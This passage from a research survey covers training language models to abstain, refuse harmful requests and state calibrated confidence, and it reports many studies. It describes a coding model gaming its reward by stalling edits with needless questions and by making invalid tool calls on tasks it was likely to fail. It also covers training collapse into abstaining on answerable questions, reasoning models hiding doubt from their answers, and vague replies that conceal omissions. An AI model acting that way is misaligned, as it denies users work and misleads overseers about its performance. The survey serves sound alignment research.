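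| Replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" and accepts every abstention | 40(1 − *p*) | 0 | Always, unless *p* is 1 |

An editor who doesn't know the year provides no feedback that would push the model toward guessing or abstaining. Letting editors discard the output doesn't help by itself, because an editor who still wants an answer has to write it whether the model guessed wrong or abstained. Abstaining leaves editors with less work than a wrong guess only when they accept "I don't know" as a finished text.

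Even then, the developer can't choose how cautious the model should be. Changing the answer to "I don't know" takes as many changes as the reverse, so the fourth editor sets the threshold at one half, and the fifth sets none. Mixing editors helps little. If some behave like the first editor and the rest like the fourth, abstaining on a question the model always gets wrong draws fewer changes than answering only when editors of the fourth kind do about half the editing.

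Preference pairs avoid the problem of size, but somebody still has to write "I don't know".

### Giving abstention its own value

A score can treat abstention as a separate outcome. Suppose a correct answer earns +1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Answering then earns, on average,

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

which is positive when *p* is greater than λ/(1+λ). With λ = 1 the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 9 it should answer above 90%. With λ = 0 a guess can't lose. A plain thumbs up or down for correctness has the same flaw, because a wrong answer and an abstention both get a thumbs down.

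In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with λ = 1, so a correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions are above average and become more likely. If correct answers outnumber wrong ones, the average is above zero and abstentions become less likely. For comparison, the researchers also tried a two-valued reward that gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions.

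The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of factual questions, without any documents in the prompt:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on the correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| SFT, with "I don't know" for questions the model never got right | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
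| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The three-valued reward removed more than half of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. Of these methods, SFT on the correct answers is closest to imitating factual corrections, and it produced the most wrong answers and no abstentions. The paper's headline figures come from CRAG, one of the four question sets, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Wrong answers there fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

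Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call their version Reinforced Hesitation and vary λ. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 0, the model never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so it had learned something about which puzzles it could solve. With λ = 20, it abstained on everything.

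The results on competition maths, with a four-billion-parameter model, were less dramatic. Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but at λ = 10 the model abstained on 34% of the problems. At λ = 1, it solved 87.6% and got 6.25% wrong. No single model was best at every penalty, so developers have to decide before training how bad a mistake is. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to follow a penalty given in its prompt, but changing that penalty had only a weak effect.

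The system around a model can also use its abstentions, for example by asking again when the model abstains. When the researchers did this with the puzzle model trained with λ = 1, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Both papers assume that the scorer knows the right answer, so a three-valued score doesn't solve the problem of an editor who doesn't know it. The score does give abstaining a value that doesn't depend on how many words the editor has to type.

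### Always abstaining, never abstaining

Several papers from 2026 found that a three-valued reward can push a model to either extreme, abstaining almost always or almost never. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on maths problems with open-ended answers. Before training, it said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time when the prompt allowed it. After reinforcement learning, it never did. Training can reward only the responses the model samples, and at the initial rate the model would abstain about once in 3,000 responses.

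Penalizing mistakes doesn't fix this. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) set the reward at 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, where τ is the confidence the model should have before it answers. If every response in the group is an answer, each reward contains the same −τ. Subtracting the group's average removes it, so the training signal is the same whether τ is high or low.

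On multiple-choice medical questions, the same Granite model went to the other extreme. Jha and colleagues gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and *r* for abstaining, and they varied *r*. To maximize its expected reward, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
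| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Granite was right about 47% of the time before training. A model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones should answer everything when the threshold is below 47% and nothing when it is above, which is close to what happened. A stronger model, Qwen-3-4B, was right 67.5% of the time before training. With the highest abstention reward, it abstained on 41% of the questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

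But training can also make a model abstain on questions it can answer. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the abstention trap in *KARL*. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which pushes the model towards abstaining. Once it always abstains, every response in a group earns the same reward, so none is better than average and learning stops. After training with the rewards +1, 0 and −1, their Qwen2.5-7B model abstained on 83% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and correct answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%.

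*TruthRL* used the same rewards and reported no such collapse. The training questions may explain the difference. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that collapse requires a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses points on average. They treat the decision to answer as a gate. The model answers with probability *a* = σ(*v*), and training adjusts *v*. For a single question, the push on *v* is

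$$a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where *m* is the average reward for answering and *v*<sub>0</sub> is the starting value of *v*. The second term in the brackets comes from the penalty for drifting away from the original model, which should pull *v* back. But the factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. So the reward for a good answer and the pull towards the original model fade together.

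A model's willingness to answer is shared across questions, so losing points on hard questions can make it less willing to answer in general. By the time it stops answering easy questions, the training signal that should correct this is almost gone. Che and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten training steps, the typical probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the typical probability stayed at 1.000. In a seven-billion-parameter model, the probability fell just as fast but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

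The average reward rises during this collapse because 0 is higher than a negative number. A developer who watches only the average reward would think training was going well.

GRPO causes a further problem, because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards in the group. Take a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer. The average is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8, so the wrong answer's normalised score is

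$$\frac{-\lambda + \lambda/8}{\lambda\sqrt{7}/8} = -\sqrt{7} \approx -2.65$$

whatever λ is. A single correct answer among seven abstentions scores +2.65. A developer who set λ = 9 to demand 90% confidence is then effectively training with λ = 1, and the model learns to answer at 50%.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest way to fix a model that never abstains is to show it examples of abstention first. Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", then applied reinforcement learning. On the maths problems, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and correct ones from 46% to 35%. Kang and colleagues had found that random assignment teaches a model the phrase but not when to use it. That may be enough here, because the reward can teach the model when to use the phrase once it produces it. Assigning "I don't know" to the questions Granite had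 got wrong worked less well, with 34% wrong and 21% correct. Jha and colleagues attribute this to the number of such examples, since about 60% of the model's answers were then "I don't know".

Gao and colleagues vary the reward for abstaining with the group of responses. If at least one response is correct, abstaining earns −1, the same as a mistake. If none is, abstaining earns +1. They first train on part of the data with rewards only for correct answers, so that the model doesn't become cautious too soon. On Natural Questions, their Llama model answered more questions than it did under the fixed rewards, with 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5%. As with Gekhman and colleagues' sampling, a lucky guess can be counted as knowledge, and training then penalizes abstaining on that question.

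In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make a gentler adjustment. They keep the fixed rewards but give abstentions more weight in training when most attempts in the group fail and less when most succeed. This improved abstention on only 17 of 31 test sets, and they trained each model just once.

Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and estimate its confidence, and a separate rule hides low-confidence answers after deployment. Because the model has no option to abstain during training, this collapse can't happen. In their tests, the rule showed 98% of the seven-billion-parameter model's answers, and 94% of those shown were correct. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activity rather than from its words.

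Terven and colleagues also left the answering model unchanged and trained a second component to predict whether each answer was right. With this component, the system answered 30.9% of trivia questions and got 14.5% of those answers wrong. With a filter based on the original model's own confidence, it answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong. But the component transferred poorly to Natural Questions, where the system scored worse than one that never answers. Their attempts to improve abstention through reinforcement learning gave inconsistent results over three runs.

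A similar component can act before the answer is complete. In *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), it estimates the chance of success after each token and stops the model when that chance falls below the value of abstaining. One model solved 16% of a set of olympiad maths problems. When it could abandon 90% of its attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for simpler stopping rules.

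### Two cases from a code editor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has used such rewards in products. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer can accept or ignore it. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average

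$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and other details. After training, the model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Multiplying these figures gives 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. If both models had the same opportunities to make suggestions, users accepted about as many as before, and the missing suggestions were mostly ones they would have rejected, as we would expect from selective abstention. Nobody had to know a right answer in advance, because the score came from the programmers' ordinary behaviour.

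Part of the reward for Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, depended on the edits it made to users' code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some of those questions were presumably useful, and Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never made asking worse than editing, so the model made fewer and fewer edits until the developers noticed and changed the reward.

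A similar gap appeared when Composer called tools, such as a command that reads a file. The developers had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so those attempts never counted against Composer. It learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Composer's incentive resembles the one in the last row of the edit-cost table, where the editor accepts every abstention. The first editor in that table fills in whatever is missing, which penalizes abstaining far too heavily. The same log of edits could train a model to guess if the developer counts the work users do when the model gives them nothing, or to stall if the developer leaves that work out.

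### Adding "I am unsure"

An edit that teaches abstention can be small. In *R-Tuning*, an early method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then trained it on the correct answers, each followed by "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly and "I am unsure" if it hadn't. For the library question, a model that had said 1912 would train on 1923 followed by "I am unsure". After training, a program can hide the answers that the model marks as unsure.

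One test used questions about things that don't exist, such as the lifespan of an invented animal. LLaMA-13B, a model from 2023, declined 98% of these questions after training with the added statements, compared with 2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers. Replacing the whole answer with a phrase such as "It is not known", instead of adding a statement, raised the figure only slightly, to 99.9%.

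Every question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that always declined would have scored 100%. On one set of answerable factual questions, the model trained on replaced answers attempted 44% and got 87% of those right, so it answered 38% of all the questions correctly. The model with ordinary fine-tuning attempted every question and got 67% right. Adding a statement instead of replacing the answer keeps the answer in the text, so the developer can decide later how much to hide.

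The additions worked because the researchers chose them by testing the model, which an editor who reads only the finished answer can't do. The test doesn't always require knowing the correct answers. In a second version, Zhang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and marked as unsure the half of the questions whose answers disagreed most. This version ranked correct answers above wrong ones at least as well as the original method in most of their comparisons.

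### When the request leaves something out

Some questions can't be answered, however much the model knows, because they leave out necessary information. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give her without mentioning her weight.

Edits should suit this case better than the library question, because anyone who reads the request carefully can see that the dog's weight is missing. But the person most likely to edit the answer is the owner, who knows the weight. Suppose the model assumes 20 kg and answers "100 mg", and the owner of a 30 kg dog changes it to "150 mg". This edit is small and correct, but a model that imitates it learns to assume a weight. To teach the right behaviour, the owner would have to replace the dose with a question about the dog's weight, which is no use to someone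 who already knows it.

*AbstentionBench* tests such cases along with five other reasons to abstain, using over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The researchers created some of them by removing the background information from ordinary maths and science problems and keeping the final question. They tested 20 models, the newest from early 2025. Most did well on questions that nobody can answer, but they often gave a definite answer when information was missing. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

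Ordinary training seems to be partly responsible. Kirichenko and colleagues compared copies of Tülu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. SFT and DPO made the model abstain more often in most situations where it should, but less often when background information was missing, with a sharp drop during SFT. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few examples of this kind. If so, even a small number of edits that turn a guessed dose into a question might help.

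Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and their reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally detect when a problem has no solution but leave this out of their answers. Some of the answers would therefore need only a short edit that adds the doubt from the reasoning, but an editor who sees only the final answer won't know about it. Allowing one of the models to reason for longer raised its accuracy but didn't improve its abstention, and sometimes made abstention worse. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the improvement stated in its title.

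Instructions help to some extent. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more when the prompt described the situations in which they should, without many more needless abstentions. Telling models the penalty for a mistake was much less effective. Mohamadi and colleagues let 11 leading models of 2025 abstain and announced penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model that got 90% right and 10% wrong would average −9.1 points per question, while a model that never answered would score 0.

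Newer models do better on some of these tests. Pan and colleagues scored models out of 100, with lower scores for failing to abstain when they should and for abstaining needlessly. On maths problems with missing or contradictory information, every version of Qwen3-8B they trained scored above 90, while versions of the older Llama-3.1-8B scored between about 75 and 79. On unanswerable questions, their eight-billion-parameter model beat three much larger commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, although those models had far more factual knowledge. So the ability to abstain doesn't depend mainly on size, and targeted training can improve it.

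The model may not even need retraining. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify requests with missing information. The system can then abstain or ask a clarifying question. In conversations with missing details, it did nearly as well with this detector as with a perfectly accurate one. Edits would then need to teach the model only how to word the question.

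Any such system needs a test that penalises needless caution as well as guessing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses 8,220 prompts from *AbstentionBench*, of which 44.7% are unanswerable, so a model can't do well by abstaining on everything. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) uses two versions of each multiple-choice question, one with the right answer among the options and one without. A developer could test the edits in the dog example the same way, by asking the question with and without the dog's weight. If the edits worked, the model would give a dose when told the weight and ask for the weight otherwise.

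## Can edits teach a model to refuse harmful requests?

Unlike abstention, refusal rarely depends on what the model knows. It is hard to teach with minimal edits because turning a harmful answer into a refusal takes a large edit. Suppose someone asks how to shoplift without getting caught, and the model drafts a 200-token list of tips. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" has almost no words in common with the list, so an editor who wants a refusal has to replace the whole draft.

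The person who made a harmful request is also unlikely to edit an answer into a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 participants harmless or malicious motives for a set of questions and showed them different kinds of reply. Participants preferred full answers whichever motive they had. Someone who asks how to shoplift is more likely to edit a refusal into a list of tips than to replace the tips with a refusal. A developer who wants refusals in the edit log therefore needs reviewers who did not make the requests.

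### How much the first words settle

The necessary change may be much smaller than the distance suggests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied two base models, which had learned to predict text but had no safety training. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and supplied the first words of each answer. The table shows how often the answers were harmful:

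| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary writing, people who begin by declining rarely go on to help, and the base models had presumably learned that pattern. Safety training seems to rely on this pattern. Qi and colleagues compared the base models with their safety-trained versions and found that their predictions differed most over the first few tokens of an answer.

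Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would concentrate on the first words of a refusal. SFT raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.98 for a first word with a probability of 0.02, but 0.05 for a later word that has a probability of 0.95 because the refusal is already under way. Lyu and colleagues prove a similar result for DPO. Their proof assumes that later words are almost certain, but in the models they measured the probabilities were closer to 0.5, so later words still receive some training, though less than the first ones.

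The training method also affects how far into an answer the effect reaches. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that trains in stages. The staged version suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO did.

Because of this concentration, training on edit logs could weaken refusals even if the logs contain no harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama model on ordinary summaries of conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, although Gemma's barely changed. Most corrected drafts are like those summaries in that they begin by doing what the user asked. Limiting how far training could shift the first five tokens kept Llama's rate at 3.2%, and its summaries were almost as good. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*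 (2026) reports that leaving the first five tokens out of training also helped, though some later tokens mattered too.

In reasoning models, the first words of the answer may be too late a place to edit. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, found that starting the reasoning with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", cut harmful answers from 37.4% to 4.5% in one small model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another. An editor who sees only the final answer can't make that change. It may also make models refuse harmless requests more often, since a longer opening of this kind raised the first model's error rate on a test of needless refusals from 5.2% to 22.4%.

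*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess each request before answering it. Training had an effect throughout the assessment, most strongly around the token that gives the decision. The smallest useful edit to such a model's output might be to change that one token, if the editor can see it.

### A refusing opening with the draft left in

These findings suggest that a reviewer could add "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" before the shoplifting tips and leave the rest unchanged. The edit would be minimal, but the training text would be a refusal followed by 200 tokens of harmful advice. Training the model to imitate this text would make the refusal more likely and also teach the model to continue with the tips. SALT would do the same, because it reinforces every word the reviewer kept. A reward based on the size of the edit would score the original draft as nearly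 right, because the edit added only about ten tokens.

A preference pair is only partly better. Let *d* be the draft and *o* the added opening. The gap that DPO tries to widen is

$$g(o + d) - g(d) = g(o) + g(d \mid o) - g(d)$$

where *g*(*d* | *o*) is the gain of the draft's text when it follows the opening. Training can widen the gap by making the opening more probable or by making the tips less probable as a direct answer, and both of these are useful. But it can also do so by making the tips more probable after a refusal.

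Some models already write answers of this kind. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of responses to biology questions, describes answers that include a refusal or disclaimer but still give procedural content. Counting refusals alone can't detect these answers. Nobody has shown that edits caused this behaviour, but training on edits that leave the draft in place would encourage it.

The simplest remedy is for the reviewer to delete the rest of the draft. That changes many tokens but takes little effort, since deleting a page is quicker than correcting it. A developer could instead train only on the inserted words and rely on the model's existing tendency to continue a refusal once it has begun. The results for base models make this plausible, though Qi and colleagues did not test it on edits.

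A full replacement can also teach a model to refuse after it has started a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama to produce the refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and the training loss covered only the refusal. This made the model suppress harmful text much further into an answer, while its win rate on ordinary tasks fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Qi and colleagues note that people are unlikely to write such disjointed examples. But when a reviewer replaces a harmful draft with a refusal, the edit record contains both texts and the request, so a program could assemble the examples.

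Deleting only the dangerous details from a draft doesn't directly train the model to refuse. If the draft begins "The best way to shoplift is" and the reviewer removes the most useful tips, the edited text still starts by complying. Training the model to imitate the edited text reinforces that opening, while DPO neither reinforces nor discourages it because both texts share it. The model may still learn to leave out those tips.

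### Revisions that produced refusals

Developers have used revision to teach refusal on a large scale. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, about 42,000 of them written by people and the rest by a model. The model critiqued each answer using one of 16 principles, chosen at random, and then revised the answer to remove the harm. It did four rounds of critique and revision per prompt, which produced about 730,000 revisions. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

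Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than the one that had written the drafts, but more harmful than a model trained on human rankings of harmlessness. It was also less helpful than either. A second stage of training on the model's own rankings reduced harmfulness much further. The critiques were often inaccurate, and for the largest models, asking for a revision without a critique worked about as well.

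The revisions seem to have kept very little of the original drafts. In a published example, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the draft offers advice on timing and on what to take. The refusal comes from the first revision, which keeps none of the draft's sentences, advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second revision makes only minimal edits, changing "against the law" to "illegal" and adding a few words at the end. Bai and colleagues report that the first revision typically removed most of the harm and later ones made minor improvements.

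The instructions asked the model to "rewrite" its answer, and a model has no need to save typing as a human editor does, so little kept the changes small. The fine-tuning also used only the revised texts, without comparing them with the drafts. The later revisions would make poor preference pairs for plain DPO, because Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs in which both responses are refusals can make a model refuse less.

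Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Second Thoughts are Best*, trained GPT-2 more directly on edits, but an algorithm produced the edits instead of an editor. For each pair of unacceptable and acceptable texts in their datasets, the algorithm found the minimal series of insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the first into the second. GPT-2 learned to write out these steps, followed by the finished text.

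On a seven-point scale, human raters judged how far each method's output improved on the original text's agreement with human values:

| Method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on acceptable texts only | 2.70 | 2.51 | 3.90 |
| Learning the edits | 3.80 | 4.87 | 3.86 |
| Learning the edits, then reinforcement learning | 4.85 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 4.20 | 3.92 | 3.06 |

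Learning the edits helped considerably on two of the three datasets. But the algorithm finds the smallest change between two fixed texts, which can be far larger than the smallest change that would make the first text acceptable. In one example, a man hides snacks in his bag and takes them into a cinema. The model's edits delete or replace everything except his name. In the new sentence, he asks a friend to bring him a snack. An editor could have kept most of the original by changing where he got the snacks or whether he hid them.

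These are therefore rewrites in the form of edits. The tasks mostly involved describing better behaviour or giving better replies in everyday situations, and the model had to repair a bad text. The results show that a model can learn from a sequence of changes, but they provide little evidence about whether it would refuse a harmful request in the first place.

### Leaving out the harmful part

A shop owner might also ask how shoplifters avoid getting caught. A general account of common methods would help the owner, while a detailed guide would mostly help a thief. Such dual-use requests have both legitimate and harmful uses, so refusing everyone and answering everyone in full are both poor policies.

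Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. It trains the model to judge whether its answer would be safe, instead of deciding only whether to accept the request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

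$$r = h \cdot s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. An informative refusal or a useful alternative also counts as helpful. Suppose the draft for the shop owner contains one borderline detail and scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.6 for safety. Its reward is 0.42. If removing the detail lowers helpfulness to 0.65 and raises safety to 1, the reward becomes 0.65. A flat refusal with a helpfulness of 0.1 would earn only 0.1.

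Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The new safety training made answers to dual-use requests safer and slightly more helpful. On malicious requests, safety was similar overall, but safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a flat refusal the lowest score.

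Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. They also rated a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe. GPT-5 showed larger gains over the earlier o3, but those models differed in many other ways.

OpenAI trained these models with scores, so the results support the aim but don't show that edits can achieve it. There are still good reasons to expect edits to suit this aim better than they suit outright refusal. Removing a harmful detail is a local change that can leave the rest of the draft alone. If a draft contains three such details, deleting any one of them usually improves it, so a series of small edits can fix the draft without making it worse along the way. It even helps that the opening shared by the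 original and edited drafts cancels out of DPO's loss, because the model should still begin by helping.

But a deletion can leave an answer that looks complete when it isn't. Zheng and colleagues tested replies that gave general information without actionable detail, which they call partial compliance. These replies reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The nine models in the study rarely wrote such replies, and the six reward models undervalued them. By their definition, though, a partially compliant reply appears cooperative, is deliberately vague, and doesn't say that anything is missing. This conflicts with the honesty developers also want. A reviewer can avoid the problem by deleting the detail and adding a sentence such as "I've left out specific techniques because they could help someone steal."

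When a draft is already a flat refusal, a reviewer could improve it by keeping the refusing first words and adding a sentence or two of explanation and constructive alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep a model's refusals while adding this kind of content, but it steers the model instead of training it on edits.

Local edits still can't cover every case. A reviewer has to recognise which details are dangerous, which in biology may require an expert. Sometimes details that look innocent separately are harmful in combination. And under OpenAI's policy, the model should refuse even general information to someone who states an intention to cause harm, so it should give the shop owner an overview of shoplifting but refuse the same overview to a self-declared thief. Reviewers could teach that difference by editing one draft twice, trimming it as a reply to the owner and replacing it with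 a refusal to the thief.

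## Can edits teach a model to say how sure it is?

A hedge is one of the smallest edits. An editor can put "possibly" or "I'm about 70% sure that" in front of the library date in a few seconds. Telling whether the hedge is apt is much harder, because calibration can only be judged over many claims and editors see them one at a time.

### What a model learns from "certainly" and "possibly"

Suppose a model writes 100 claims, each with the word "certainly", and 70 of them are true. Nothing in the prompts or in the model's internal activity separates the true claims from the false ones. An editor who can check the claims leaves "certainly" on the 70 true ones and changes it to "possibly" on the other 30.

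Each of these edits is sensible. But the model has the same information about every claim, so unless it memorises them individually, SFT can only teach it a single probability *a* of writing "certainly". The average loss is

$$-0.7\log a - 0.3\log(1-a)$$

which is lowest at *a* = 0.7. The trained model therefore writes "certainly" 70% of the time and "possibly" 30% of the time, with no connection to the truth. In the next 100 claims, about 49 of the 70 marked "certainly" will be true, and about 21 of the 30 marked "possibly". Both shares are 70%, so the words carry no information. The honest wording would be "I'm 70% sure" on every claim, and that never appeared in the training data.

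The other conversions do no better. Only the 30 changed claims produce preference pairs, and "possibly" is the preferred version in all 30, so DPO pushes the model towards "possibly" everywhere. With edit cost, suppose the editor would also change "possibly" to "certainly" on true claims. Writing "certainly" then leads to 0.3 edits per claim on average and writing "possibly" leads to 0.7, so the model minimizes edits by writing "certainly" every time.

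The model that learned by imitation does contain the right number, since it gives the word "certainly" a probability of 0.7. A program with access to that probability could report it, but the reader sees only the word that the program picked. If the model has some information about which claims are true, the probability will vary from claim to claim and the words will become partly informative, as "I am sure" and "I am unsure" did in R-Tuning.

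### Scoring the stated confidence

A developer can instead have the model state a number and penalize it with a scoring rule. The Brier penalty is (*q* − *a*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *a* is now 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. For a claim that is true with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The rule works because, in the second form, the first term doesn't depend on what the model states, and the second is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true probability. With *p* = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 0.9 gives 0.25 and stating 1.0 gives 0.30. The model that mixes its words also does worse than the honest one, with an expected penalty of 0.285 if "certainly" counts as 1.0 and "possibly" as 0.5.

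Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added this penalty to reinforcement learning. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the Brier penalty is subtracted from either. The expected reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. The reward for correctness is essential. On the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an answer it knows to be wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. The choice of rule matters too. With the logarithmic penalty, another common rule, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0, while an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

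The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each drew on two paragraphs of text. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the prompts, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
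|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

A low calibration error doesn't show that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model that always said "62%" would also score close to zero on the first task. But the stated confidences did help somewhat to distinguish them. A right answer had a 69% chance of getting a higher confidence than a wrong one, compared with 50%, the same as guessing, for the model rewarded only for correctness.

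The method makes answers longer because the model reasons about its uncertainty before giving a number. This raised the average length from 92 tokens to 249. Without the reasoning step, the model used 113 tokens and its calibration error was 0.09. Merely prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty barely helped, leaving its error at 0.34.

When Damani and colleagues trained a model on maths, starting with supervised fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis improved calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without it. A calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests is still large, and they note that the model could still assign high confidence to several contradictory answers.

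*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the method to train models that reason about a distribution of answers, and *RL-ARC* (2026) extends it by also using the confidence that a model states during its reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, a model stated low confidence in most of its errors. Its analysis suggests that the pretrained model already had the underlying signal, and that training mainly improved how the model put it into words. If so, training may need to make only a fairly small change.

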